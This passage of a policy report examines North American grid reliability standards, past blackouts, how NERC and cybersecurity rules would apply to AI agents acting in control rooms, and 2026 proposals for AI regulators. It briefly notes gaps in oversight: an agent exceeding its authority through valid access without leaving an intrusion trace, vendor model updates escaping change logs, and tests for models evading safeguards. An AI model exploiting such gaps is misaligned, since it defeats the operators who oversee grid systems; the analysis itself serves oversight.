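The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011 is more damaging to the case for the standards. A technician's mistake at an Arizona substation disconnected a single 500 kV line. Under the N-1 rule, the grid should have withstood the loss. But over the next 11 minutes, the line's power moved onto neighbouring networks and overloaded them, and automatic equipment at the San Onofre nuclear plant separated San Diego from the network to the north. About 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California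 and Mexico lost power, some for up to 12 hours.

A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that operators had not been running the system in a secure N-1 state. They had planned poorly for the next day's conditions and could not see enough of their neighbours' networks, much like the operators in Ohio eight years earlier. Several organisations later paid penalties to settle alleged violations, including WECC, which at the time both enforced the standards in the West and served as the region's reliability coordinator.

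The blackout involved gaps in the standards as well as violations of them. Some of the lines that mattered operated below 100 kV, and companies had not treated them as part of the bulk-power system in their studies. Four years of audits had also not caught serious planning weaknesses at several companies.

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas and neighbouring states just as people needed more electricity for heating. More than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, some for four days. The Texas comptroller, cited by Macey and colleagues, estimated that the storm caused at least 210 deaths and cost $80 billion to $130 billion.

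Texas is largely exempt from FERC's regulation of electricity prices, but NERC's standards apply there. None of them required a power plant to prepare for freezing weather. A joint inquiry by FERC, NERC and the regional entities found that freezing equipment was the largest cause of plant failures, followed by problems with fuel, mostly natural gas. Of the failures from freezing, 81% happened at temperatures that the owner had said the plant could withstand.

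Operators followed the emergency standards. When frequency dropped dangerously low on 15 February, they ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts in Texas. If frequency had stayed below 59.4 hertz for about five minutes longer, more generators could have disconnected automatically, and the Texas grid might have collapsed for weeks. Following the standards helped prevent a much worse disaster, but it could not replace the missing power. Some of the cuts also hit gas facilities, which further reduced the fuel supply.

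### Twelve years from a warning to a winter rule

The 2021 Texas freeze was foreseeable. The state had ordered rolling blackouts during a freeze in December 1989, and state regulators afterwards recommended that plants protect their equipment. Another freeze forced rolling blackouts in February 2011, and many of the plants that had failed in 1989 failed again.

In August 2011, FERC and NERC published a joint report on the second freeze, recommending better winter preparation. NERC followed it with a voluntary guideline. After a cold snap in 2014, NERC again explained how equipment had failed, but Texas grid operators ignored its recommendations, according to a Texas Tribune investigation cited by Macey and colleagues. Plants in the south-central states also failed in January 2018, and in 2019 FERC and NERC staff called for a mandatory standard.

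NERC was still drafting a winter standard when the 2021 storm struck. FERC approved the first winter requirements that August, and they took effect on 1 April 2023. Plant owners had to have a plan for cold weather, inspect their freeze protection and train their staff. Winter Storm Elliott struck in December 2022, before the requirements were binding, and operators in the Southeast had to cut off power to customers.

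A stricter standard took effect in October 2024 and requires plants to be able to run at a specified low temperature. FERC had sent an earlier version back for changes because its exceptions were too vague. Almost 12 years passed between the 2011 report and the first binding rule, and 13 before the stricter one. The vegetation standard, by contrast, took just over three years from the final report on the 2003 blackout.

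The inquiry into the 2021 storm estimated that protecting four types of power plant component from ice and cold could have reduced outages in the Texas grid by 67%. If that is roughly right, a binding rule written in 2012 could have prevented much of the disaster, provided companies had obeyed it.

Plants have since done better in the cold. Grid operators made no deliberate power cuts during record low temperatures in January 2024, and the American Public Power Association says that NERC credited winter preparation for part of an improvement in 2025. Winter Storm Fern was a harder test in January 2026. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) reports that the cold and ice affected two-thirds of the continent. A joint review found that unplanned plant outages had fallen sharply, and FERC (2026) said the review showed better preparation and coordination. *Unplanned power plant outages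 fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that electricity transfers between regions were also key to avoiding planned blackouts.

This is encouraging, but other things had changed besides NERC's standards. Texas passed its own law on winter preparation in 2021, and companies had seen how expensive a frozen plant could be. Storms also differ from one another. Regional entities will have more evidence if they check which plants met the requirements and compare how those plants performed. Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2026) lists one of the cold-weather standards among this year's priorities for monitoring and enforcement.

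### Does NERC favour established power plants?

Macey and colleagues argue that such delays reflect an "incumbency bias" at NERC, a tendency to favour the companies and technologies that already dominate the industry. They say NERC has concentrated on having enough large plants that can run whenever needed, has written standards with those plants in mind, and has paid too little attention to batteries, small local grids and stronger links between regions. They also argue that outdated standards help to justify market rules that favour fossil-fuel plants over renewable energy. They recommend more direct government oversight.

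First and Faugust, the two FERC lawyers, give a much more favourable account. They describe 20 years in which the system moved from rigid rules to more flexible, risk-based ones, while keeping federal oversight and producing "demonstrable reliability benefits". They add that FERC has repeatedly supported new approaches when it expected them to improve reliability. Their evidence comes mainly from FERC's decisions on jurisdiction, standards and enforcement, which show that the system can adapt but cannot establish that the adaptations prevented outages.

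The record supports the charge that NERC is slow better than the charge that it is biased towards established plants. NERC took almost ten years after the Blue Cut Fire to bring small solar and wind plants under its standards, although a body that simply protected established plants would have had good reason to regulate these new competitors quickly. In April 2026 its board acknowledged that planning studies had failed to predict losses of data centre demand that NERC had been analysing since 2022. The delay to the winter rules fits the charge of bias better, because it spared the owners of existing plants the cost of protecting them from the cold.

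Recent events also support part of what Macey and colleagues say about technology. Coal and gas plants became less dependable in 2025, and links between regions helped avoid blackouts in the winter of 2026. But NERC itself now reports the benefits of newer equipment. In its 2025 report, NERC credits batteries with helping California meet demand on summer evenings and says they can support frequency in the West when a large plant fails. Some of the complaint is also better directed at Congress, which barred NERC's standards from requiring anyone to build a line or a power plant.

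### How much credit do the standards deserve?

The case that mandatory standards improved reliability is most convincing for the vegetation standard, because it targets a specific failure, companies can measure whether they comply, and that failure then became rarer. Some of the improvement would probably have happened under voluntary rules, because the 2003 blackout gave every utility a reason to trim its trees. Misoperations and winter failures have also declined, but it is harder to separate the effect of the standards from that of other efforts.

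Researchers could learn more by comparing lines and utilities that the rules treat differently. The vegetation standard covers nearly all lines at 230 kV but few at 138 kV. If trees grow into the covered lines less often, after allowing for differences in height and location, the standard is probably the reason. Federal power agencies cannot be fined, so comparing them with private utilities might show whether the threat of a fine changes behaviour.

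Until someone does this work, the record supports the limited claim that binding rules can reduce a known hazard when they are specific and auditors can check them. The grid offers much less evidence that an industry body will write such rules before the hazard causes a disaster. That matters for AI autonomy because most of the hazards of AI in a control room have yet to appear. It matters even more for frontier models, because waiting for the first disaster could do far more harm.

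## How do existing rules treat machines, including AI, that act without an operator?

Machines have acted alone on the grid for decades. Protective relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second, and automatic generation control adjusts power plants all day. NERC's standards allow this where engineers can state in advance what a machine will do. The standards also require an outside review of one class of machine, the remedial action scheme, before it enters service. An AI agent might do similar work without such a review, because none of the standards that would cover it mentions AI.

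### Approval before service

A remedial action scheme detects set grid conditions and acts without waiting for a person. It may disconnect a generator, cut off some customers or switch lines. NERC describes the conditions as "predetermined" in its definition, which FERC repeated when it approved the current standard. Such a scheme ranks highest on the four-step scale of autonomy because operators learn of its actions after they happen.

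Companies build remedial action schemes to solve a reliability problem or to get more use out of existing lines. Each scheme is custom-made, and errors in one can affect other companies' networks. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) contains the governing standard, PRC-012-2, which FERC approved in September 2017. The first version was among the 24 standards that FERC held back in 2007.

PRC-012-2 has nine requirements. The planning coordinator in the table is the organisation that studies how an area's network will perform in future years.

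| Requirement | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Owner | Send the reliability coordinator a detailed description before starting, functionally modifying or retiring a scheme |
| R2 | Reliability coordinator | Review it and reply in writing within four full calendar months, or on an agreed schedule |
| R3 | Owner | Resolve every reliability problem the coordinator identifies, and obtain approval, before going ahead |
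| R4 | Planning coordinator | Re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years |
| R5 | Owner | Help analyse each operation, and each failure to operate, within 120 days or on an agreed schedule |
| R6 | Owner | Help write a plan to correct any deficiency and submit it within six months |
| R7 | Owner | Carry out the plan and tell the coordinator about changes and completion |
| R8 | Owner | Help test the scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if its possible impact is limited |
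| R9 | Reliability coordinator | Update a database of schemes at least once a year |

The coordinator cannot approve a scheme by staying silent. FERC states that the coordinator must complete its review before the scheme enters service, and a coordinator that misses the deadline violates the standard.

NERC gave the job of reviewing schemes to reliability coordinators because they see the widest area and are less likely than other candidates to have a stake in the scheme. NERC recommends a panel of specialists in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. NERC and FERC set the procedure but leave the engineering judgement, including approval of individual schemes, to an organisation that knows the local network.

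### One scheme from application to test

Suppose a power plant has three 200-megawatt units. Two lines connect it to a city, and each can safely carry 400 megawatts. Under the N-1 rule, operators would have to limit the plant to 400 megawatts at all times, because the loss of one line would shift all the plant's power to the other. The owner proposes a scheme that monitors both lines and trips one unit if either line disconnects. The plant can then normally run at 600 megawatts, because the scheme would cut its output to 400 before the remaining line overheated.

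The owner's description must include the trigger (the loss of either line) and the action (tripping one unit). It must also cover the equipment, the detection logic and its settings, the studies behind the design, and the test procedure. This scheme has to act only when the two lines together carry more than 400 megawatts, so the description would also give that figure.

The coordinator has to consider what happens if the scheme malfunctions. For example, a faulty component might trip a unit while both lines are healthy. The grid would then have to remain stable, avoid a cascading outage, and keep voltages and line loadings within limits. It would probably meet these requirements after losing 200 megawatts, since operators already prepare for the sudden loss of a unit.

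Failing to act would be worse, because it would leave 600 megawatts on a line that can carry 400. The standard therefore requires that the failure of any single component not prevent the grid from performing as it should. The owner might comply by installing two sets of sensors and communication links.

The coordinator may relax these rules for a scheme it designates as "limited impact", meaning that neither kind of error could contribute to a cascading outage or similar collapse. The plant's scheme might qualify if studies showed that an overload would affect only the local area. Under PRC-012-2, an older western category of local schemes initially counted as equivalent. That category excluded any scheme whose failure could cause the loss of 300 megawatts of customer demand or 1,000 megawatts of generation.

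The review also covers interactions with other automatic equipment. If a neighbour's scheme tripped a 500-megawatt plant after the same line failure, the two schemes would together remove 700 megawatts at once. Each owner might consider its own scheme harmless, but the coordinator could see the combined effect.

Two years later, a storm disconnects one of the lines and the scheme trips a unit. The owner and the coordinator's other participants have 120 days to establish whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme worked as designed, and whether it solved the problem or caused any new ones. A correct operation can count as a functional test. If the unit tripped too slowly, the owner must submit a plan to correct the fault, but the standard sets no fixed deadline for finishing the work.

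The owner also needs a new review if it changes what the scheme does. If the utility connects a new substation partway along one of the lines, for example, the scheme has three sections of line to monitor, so the owner must add inputs and rewrite the logic. NERC treats this as a functional modification. Lowering the threshold from 400 to 380 megawatts would not count, nor would replacing a relay with a similar one, unless the owner used the new relay to add logic.

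### Why a learned system would not fit

This kind of review depends on fixed logic, a stated trigger and a bounded action. Each of the plant's two lines is either in service or out, which gives four combinations. An engineer can write down the correct response to each and test them all. If an AI agent read the status of 20 lines, there would be more than a million combinations, not counting differences in how much power each line was carrying.

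Reviewers could test a sample of those combinations, but they would have less reason to expect the agent to behave well in the rest. The Texas grid operator ERCOT notes that experts may distrust recommendations from complex models because they cannot see how the models produce them. It also considers large language models, which most AI agents run on, too unpredictable to rely on in critical applications, though useful as supporting tools under expert supervision.

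Retraining would also cause a problem, because PRC-012-2 requires a new review for any change to a scheme's logic unless the change only corrects an existing error. If a utility retrained its model every three months, it would replace each version before a four-month review had ended. The utility could freeze the model instead, but it would lose some of the benefit of a system that learns.

PRC-012-2 may not cover an agent that works out for itself which conditions call for action, because the standard applies to remedial action schemes, which NERC's glossary defines as responding to "predetermined" conditions. The glossary also excludes several kinds of equipment from that definition, including automatic generation control and automatic sequences that a system operator starts by hand. A utility could argue that an agent shifting output between plants resembles automatic generation control,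 or that an agent an operator switches on each morning resembles a manually started sequence.

If those arguments succeeded, an agent with far wider authority would not need the approval required for a simple scheme that could only trip one 200-megawatt unit. NERC could prevent this by changing the definition, but the nine requirements would still be designed for a machine whose behaviour the owner can write down.

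PRC-012-2 is nonetheless a closer precedent for approving AI autonomy than any rule on model releases. The coordinator approves one installation's authority to take particular actions at a particular place, rather than the relay as a product. The same relay could need a separate review at another plant.

### Operator certification and authority

If a utility let an AI agent make the 100-megawatt shift from the earlier control-room example without human approval, the operating standards would still apply. However, they are written as if people make such decisions.

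PER-003, the standard on operator credentials, requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to staff their real-time positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. On a strict reading, only a certified person may perform the reliability tasks of those positions, which would rule out an agent acting alone. On a looser reading, a utility complies as long as certified staff are on duty, even if software performs most of the tasks. The looser reading seems closer to current practice, since automatic generation control already handles much of the balancing of supply and demand. But it would let a utility comply even if its certified operator had little real control.

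TOP-001, which covers transmission operations, requires each transmission operator to maintain reliability in its area by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions to others. A power plant must obey an operating instruction unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by "operating personnel", so a message from an AI agent would probably not qualify.

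If the agent in the example told a plant owned by another company to reduce output by 50 megawatts, the plant would therefore have no duty under TOP-001 to comply until a person repeated the command. This limits what an agent can do alone across company boundaries, but the limit is much weaker where the utility owns the plants or already controls them electronically.

If an AI agent overloaded a line, the regional entity would take action against the utility, just as it would if an employee had made the mistake.

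### What the cybersecurity standards would catch

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that adjusted generators' output would normally run on such a computer, but a tool that only helped staff plan next month's maintenance probably would not. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that tools outside the standards can still create operational risk, so a utility should list all its tools before deciding which ones the standards cover.

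CIP-004 requires training and background checks for people who have access to important systems. Some in the industry have suggested changing it so that AI agents could receive similar access. A February 2026 post on Energy Central, an industry website, opposed this, arguing that nobody can conclusively audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. It concluded that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid.

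That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Nobody can conclusively audit a human operator either, and utilities manage that risk by limiting what each person can do and keeping records. The post's case against background checks for software is stronger, because a person's history is some guide to how they will behave next year, while an agent can behave differently after a single update.

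CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, should in principle catch such updates. It requires a utility to record a baseline for each important system, including its operating system, installed software and security patches, and to authorise any departure from it. But Ampyx Cyber warns that when a vendor changes the model behind an AI tool, the tool's behaviour can change while the baseline stays the same. The utility's change process may therefore miss the update. A new data source or a newly enabled feature can have the same effect.

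Reconstructing an accident would require a different set of records. CIP-007, which covers the day-to-day security of systems, includes logging security events. For an agent, Ampyx Cyber would have utilities check whether they also record its prompts, its use of other software and any changes in its privileges. An agent that used valid access to exceed its authority might leave no trace of an intrusion.

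The stricter CIP requirements also apply only to systems that NERC ranks as having a medium or high impact on the grid. In a review of its security standards, NERC (2026) found that most of the grid's operational technology now falls outside those ranks. Many of the agents at the thirty small utilities in the earlier example would probably run on low-impact systems, for which the standards require much less, however large the agents' combined effect. FERC has raised a similar concern about a coordinated cyberattack on many low-impact systems.

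Cloud computing makes the standards harder to apply because many AI models run on a vendor's computers rather than in the utility's control room. NERC is considering a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards designed for cloud and third-party systems. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes this approach as more flexible than the existing rules. The approach could make AI easier to use in grid operations, but it addresses security, and a secure agent could still have too much authority.

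### What NERC and FERC have said about AI

NERC set out its position most fully in a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper covered only narrow AI, which developers train for specific situations and which would not work outside them. For example, a model trained to predict solar output would not reliably predict wind. The paper treated AI as an aid to system operators, who would keep the final input.

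NERC surveyed and interviewed industry decision-makers for the paper. According to the American Public Power Association, their answers ranged from actively avoiding AI to embracing it, and some companies already used it in real-time operations. NERC concluded that debating whether to allow the technology was no longer helpful. It offered questions for companies to consider before adopting a tool, but companies are not required to answer them.

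Much of the paper was about people. NERC argued that new control-room technology has often failed at first because its designers gave too little thought to how operators would work with it. It rejected designs that treat people as hazards to keep out of the process. It also warned that an AI tool frees an operator's attention only if managers do not fill the time with other tasks. This matters for any rule that relies on a person being able to object.

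The paper's focus on narrow AI has dated quickly. NERC counted text generators such as GPT as narrow, but that label poorly fits a general-purpose agent that can read alarms, run studies and operate other software. The paper's advice on operators' attention would still apply to such an agent, but its assumption that a tool has one well-defined job would not.

NERC's other statements have focused more on benefits and security than on authority. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Energy Department after a 2023 executive order on AI, focused on how AI could support reliability. In January 2026, NERC published the review of its security standards, the CIP Roadmap. A NERC manager's presentation, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), listed AI among the emerging risks against which NERC meant to evaluate the standards.

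NERC began that review with 34 risks and assessed 22 of them in full. Its main recommendations were to require stronger login checks, protect data sent over public networks and give higher priority to rules for cloud services. They did not include a standard on AI. According to the American Public Power Association, a NERC vice president acknowledged that grid operations were changing faster than the standards.

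Data centres' electricity use has been a more immediate AI problem for FERC. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) reported that data centres were the focus of FERC's annual reliability conference on 21 October 2026. This priority is understandable because data centres, unlike AI agents in control rooms, have already caused large disturbances.

Interest in using AI to run the grid is growing. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is paying for tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). PJM held its first summit on applying AI to its own work in October. Le Xie, a PJM board member, urged the industry to approach the technology with "responsible optimism" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

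As of early December 2026, no grid operator is publicly known to let a learned system act alone on the bulk-power system. The machine-learning tools that ERCOT listed as in use in 2025 forecast the behaviour of batteries and large customers, and detect unusual market prices. Zhang and colleagues found that agent prototypes had run only in simulation as of August 2026. However, a utility could have gone further without announcing it, and nobody keeps a database of AI agents like the one reliability coordinators keep of remedial action schemes.

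### Rules from outside NERC

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Wills summarises them for plant operators in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. Under the principles, companies should understand the technology's weaknesses, assess each proposed use, assign responsibility for it, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback for when the AI fails.

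One part of the guidance comes close to a rule on autonomy. A plant's assessment should determine whether the AI only makes recommendations or can directly influence controls. Wills notes that read-only and advisory tools generally carry less risk. A plant should also set safe operating thresholds, watch for models that become less accurate as conditions change, and keep logs. These precautions are sensible but voluntary, and the plant judges for itself whether it has met them.

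The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers more of the supply chain. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. This probably includes an agent that relieves overloaded power lines, but not one that only forecasts electricity prices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

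Most of those duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks, document the design, build in logging, and ensure that people can oversee and stop the system. For electricity systems, the provider assesses its own compliance before the system goes into use. The utility, as "deployer", must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign competent people to oversee it.

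The EU AI Act requires oversight that suits a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but does not cap how much the system may do alone. This leaves the provider a lot of discretion. The Act does not require an outside engineer to study the local network first, whereas a reliability coordinator does so for a remedial action scheme.

The Act handles learning systems better than PRC-012-2 could. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that occur as the system learns do not count as substantial if they fall within what the provider described in advance. It is hard to write a description that leaves the system room to learn but still meaningfully limits how it can change.

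Montana passed a much lighter law in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act mainly limits the state's power to restrict the private use of computers, but it contains one duty for critical infrastructure. If an AI system wholly or partly controls such a facility, the deployer must develop a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The deployer writes the policy after putting the system into use, and the law does not require a regulator to approve it.

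### Who is answerable?

The rules differ in whom they hold responsible and in what they require before a system may act.

| Rule | Who is answerable | Check before the system acts |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-012-2 | Owner of the scheme | Approval by the reliability coordinator |
| NERC's operating and cybersecurity standards | Registered entity | None designed for AI |
| CISA-led principles | Plant or utility, voluntarily | Its own assessment |
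| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Mainly the provider, with some duties for the utility | The provider's own assessment, from December 2027 |
| Montana's 2025 law | Deployer | None |

In the United States, responsibility therefore rests almost entirely with the company that uses the AI. This follows the logic of section 215 and has a practical advantage, because the utility decides how much authority to give an agent and can withdraw it within minutes.

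The arrangement works less well for faults that the utility cannot see or control. NERC found that outside companies have remote access to many power plants, and perhaps nearly all new ones. Some of these companies control equipment as well as monitor or maintain it, but NERC has not registered them. A vendor could run the same AI system at dozens of plants while each owner answered to NERC only for its own site.

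Suppose the thirty utilities in the earlier example all buy their agent from one vendor, which built it on another company's frontier model. The model's developer releases an update, the vendor installs it, and the agents begin to misread a common disturbance. NERC's standards would hold each utility responsible for its own 20 megawatts. Neither the vendor nor the developer would have violated a reliability standard, although only they could have prevented all thirty errors.

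The EU's AI Act would apply to the vendor, as the provider of a high-risk system. The developer has separate duties under the Act if its model is general-purpose, but these concern the model itself, not its use in a particular control room. If there is no vendor and a utility gives a general-purpose AI system that was not designed for the grid a safety role there, the utility becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

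American utilities can try to fill the gap with contracts. NERC's supply chain standard, CIP-013, already requires them to manage vendors' security risks when they buy important systems, though it does not bind the vendors. A utility could insist on notice before each model update, the right to refuse it, and access to the vendor's logs after an accident. A large utility might get those terms, but a small one buying a standard cloud service from a frontier developer would have little bargaining power and would still have to pay any fine.

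## Who has proposed a similar body for AI, and what would it approve?

Between 2024 and 2026, several writers, companies and officials proposed an industry-based regulator for AI, and some named NERC as a model. The proposed regulators would oversee the companies that build frontier models, usually when they are about to release one. None of the regulators described here would decide how much an AI system may do on its own in a control room.

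### A NERC for AI developers

Christopher Covino pointed out in the 2024 essay for CEPA that a company can do little about a bad update from its software supplier. That summer, an update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights and faced investigations and lawsuits, but Covino expected CrowdStrike to avoid legal liability. The thirty utilities in the earlier example would be in Delta's position if their AI vendor installed a faulty model.

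Covino wanted Congress to give an industry body the power to write and enforce standards for AI developers. A technically competent federal agency would oversee the body, much as FERC oversees NERC. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could become that body, as NERC grew out of a voluntary council.

Covino's case for self-regulation was largely political. A California bill, SB-1047, originally proposed a new state division to set and enforce standards for developers, but lawmakers changed it drastically after the industry objected. Covino thought Congress would block anything similar but might accept a body in which industry wrote the rules. The essay did not specify which models the standards would cover, whether the body would approve each release, or what penalties it could impose.

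### Thomas's two versions

Mark Thomas has made the most detailed proposal discussed here. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026), he argued that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers. Independent power companies faced much the same pressure after the 1990s. Thomas would make membership of a self-regulatory body compulsory, so that no developer could gain by testing less than its rivals.

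If a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, for example, the April proposal would require its developer to run further safety tests and submit the results before releasing it. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to reduce the risk or withhold the model. If the developer released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. In extreme cases, the body could bar a developer from operating.

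Thomas's April proposal gave every member company a seat on the body's board. Under the fuller design Thomas published in July, the members would elect representatives to the board, and independent governors would outnumber those representatives by two or three. The proposed supervisor also changed, from a new agency to one built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Thomas reasoned that because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, the body's own board would have to provide most of its independence.

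The design draws more on FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, than on NERC. But developers' safety officers would form a committee modelled on NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee, which can warn NERC's board about new risks. Companies that sell computing power would fund the body through a charge that they pass on to their customers, much as electricity users ultimately pay for NERC.

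Under Thomas's proposal, the body would regulate releases, and its examiners could also audit how a developer selects data, trains a model and monitors it after release. Models that a developer uses only internally would have to pass safety tests too.

### Google's FARO and Hassabis's standards body

Google's June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, lists NERC first among its models for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The FARO would have a board of independent directors and industry representatives, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Initially, a developer would join if it had trained a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A test of dangerous capabilities would later replace this threshold.

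At first the FARO would approve very little. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an independent auditor once a year to check that it had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had kept to its framework and tested the model properly. It could then release the model without the FARO's approval, whereas the owner of a remedial action scheme needs the reliability coordinator's approval. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, it could require auditors to check the models themselves.

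Google describes NERC and its other examples as bodies that write and enforce binding rules, but it proposes no penalties for the FARO. Google's president of global affairs calls the audits voluntary in a summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). The white paper mentions a government veto but not a power to order new rules, which FERC has used hundreds of times. Without penalties or a government power to order new rules, the FARO would resemble NERC before 2005 more than NERC today.

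Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a stronger proposal in July. His paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities. It might update the tests every quarter, and would eventually write some itself so that developers could not tune their models to pass them.

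Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

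Thirty days is short compared with grid reviews. A reliability coordinator may take four months to review a scheme that only trips one generator. But the coordinator studies the network around that generator, while Hassabis's body would test a model without knowing where customers might use it.

### The plan linked to Scott Bessent

Disputes with AI companies gave the Trump administration reasons to consider a new regulator. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI changed another model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a more predictable system.

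Under the plan, an independent regulator would vet models and, like FINRA, report to the SEC. AI companies and financial firms would help set its standards. The plan did not yet specify what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, pointed out that the FINRA-style plans also left open whether the regulator would have guaranteed access to models. They would have the regulator certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a test of one model at one time is of little use once the model changes. A grid agent that its owner kept retraining would raise the same problem.

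The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. The order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk.

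Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and earned $600 million a year from AI would meet Anthropic's criteria but not Google's initial threshold.

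The framework gives several options for stopping dangerous models. An agency might fine the developer, prohibit further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One safeguard would let the agency act only on listed grounds, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. Another would require it to ask a court for each remedy.

Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals are closer than Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggested. It presented Amodei as favouring a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and Hassabis as favouring an industry-funded body that would start with voluntary reviews. But Amodei would let private organisations evaluate models, and Anthropic's framework says lawmakers could start with lighter enforcement. Hassabis expects the voluntary reviews to become compulsory. They still differ over whether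 a government agency or an industry-funded body should make the final decision.

Amodei also borrows only part of what the FAA does. The agency certifies airlines and pilots as well as aircraft, so it controls who may fly an approved aircraft and under what conditions. Amodei proposes nothing similar for businesses that use AI. An AI regulator that also certified those businesses would come much closer to approving a utility's use of an agent.

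OpenAI published a federal blueprint in the same month, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analysed it provision by provision. Thomas notes that OpenAI, too, saw CAISI as the source of expertise for a regulator.

### The proposals compared

In the table, "developers" means companies that build frontier models.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Supervisor | Whom it binds | What it approves, and when | Sanctions | Status |
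|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covino | Industry body | A competent federal agency | AI developers | Not specified | Not specified | Essay, 2024 |
| Thomas | Industry body with an independent majority on its board | Agency built around CAISI | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with separate rules for users of open-weight models | Models, before release or internal use | Extra testing, fines, suspension | Essays, April and July 2026 |
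| Google | FARO | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Developers, at first above 10²⁶ operations | Nothing at first; developers attest before release | Not specified | White paper, June 2026 |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body | Federal government, agency not named | Developers whose models reach set benchmarks | Models, up to 30 days before release; voluntary at first | No US deployment, once tests are compulsory | Essay, July 2026 |
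| Bessent's plan | New regulator, with industry | SEC | Developers | Models; details undecided | Undecided | Under White House review in July; draft order stalled by late August |
| Amodei | Congress and a federal agency | The agency itself, possibly through the courts | Large developers above 10²⁵ operations | Models, after third-party tests; government could block release | Fines, bans on release, limits on models in use | Essay and framework, June 2026 |

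All six proposals concern frontier models or their developers, and none covers how much authority a utility gives an AI system. Some mention autonomy. Thomas lists autonomous AI behaviour among the dangers, Amodei would test for loss of control, and Hassabis would check whether agents try to get around their safeguards. Such tests would show whether a model tends to escape its controls. A utility would want the results, but it would still have to decide whether its agent may shift 20 megawatts or 200.

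Thomas's July design comes closest to regulating the control room. A utility that wanted to run a Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers could use only a model on the supervisor's register. It would also have to attest that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards. The supervisor would have some control over which model the utility used, but not over what the utility let the model do.

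Google would leave applications of less capable models to existing law. A grid agent built on such a model would then fall under NERC standards that do not mention AI.

### A copy of NERC for water

H.R. 2594, introduced in the U.S. House in April 2025, would copy the NERC model for water systems by creating a Water Risk and Resilience Organization. The Environmental Protection Agency would certify it, as FERC certified NERC. According to LegisTrack's *HR 2594*, the organisation would have exclusive authority to propose cybersecurity rules for water and sewage systems serving 3,300 people or more.

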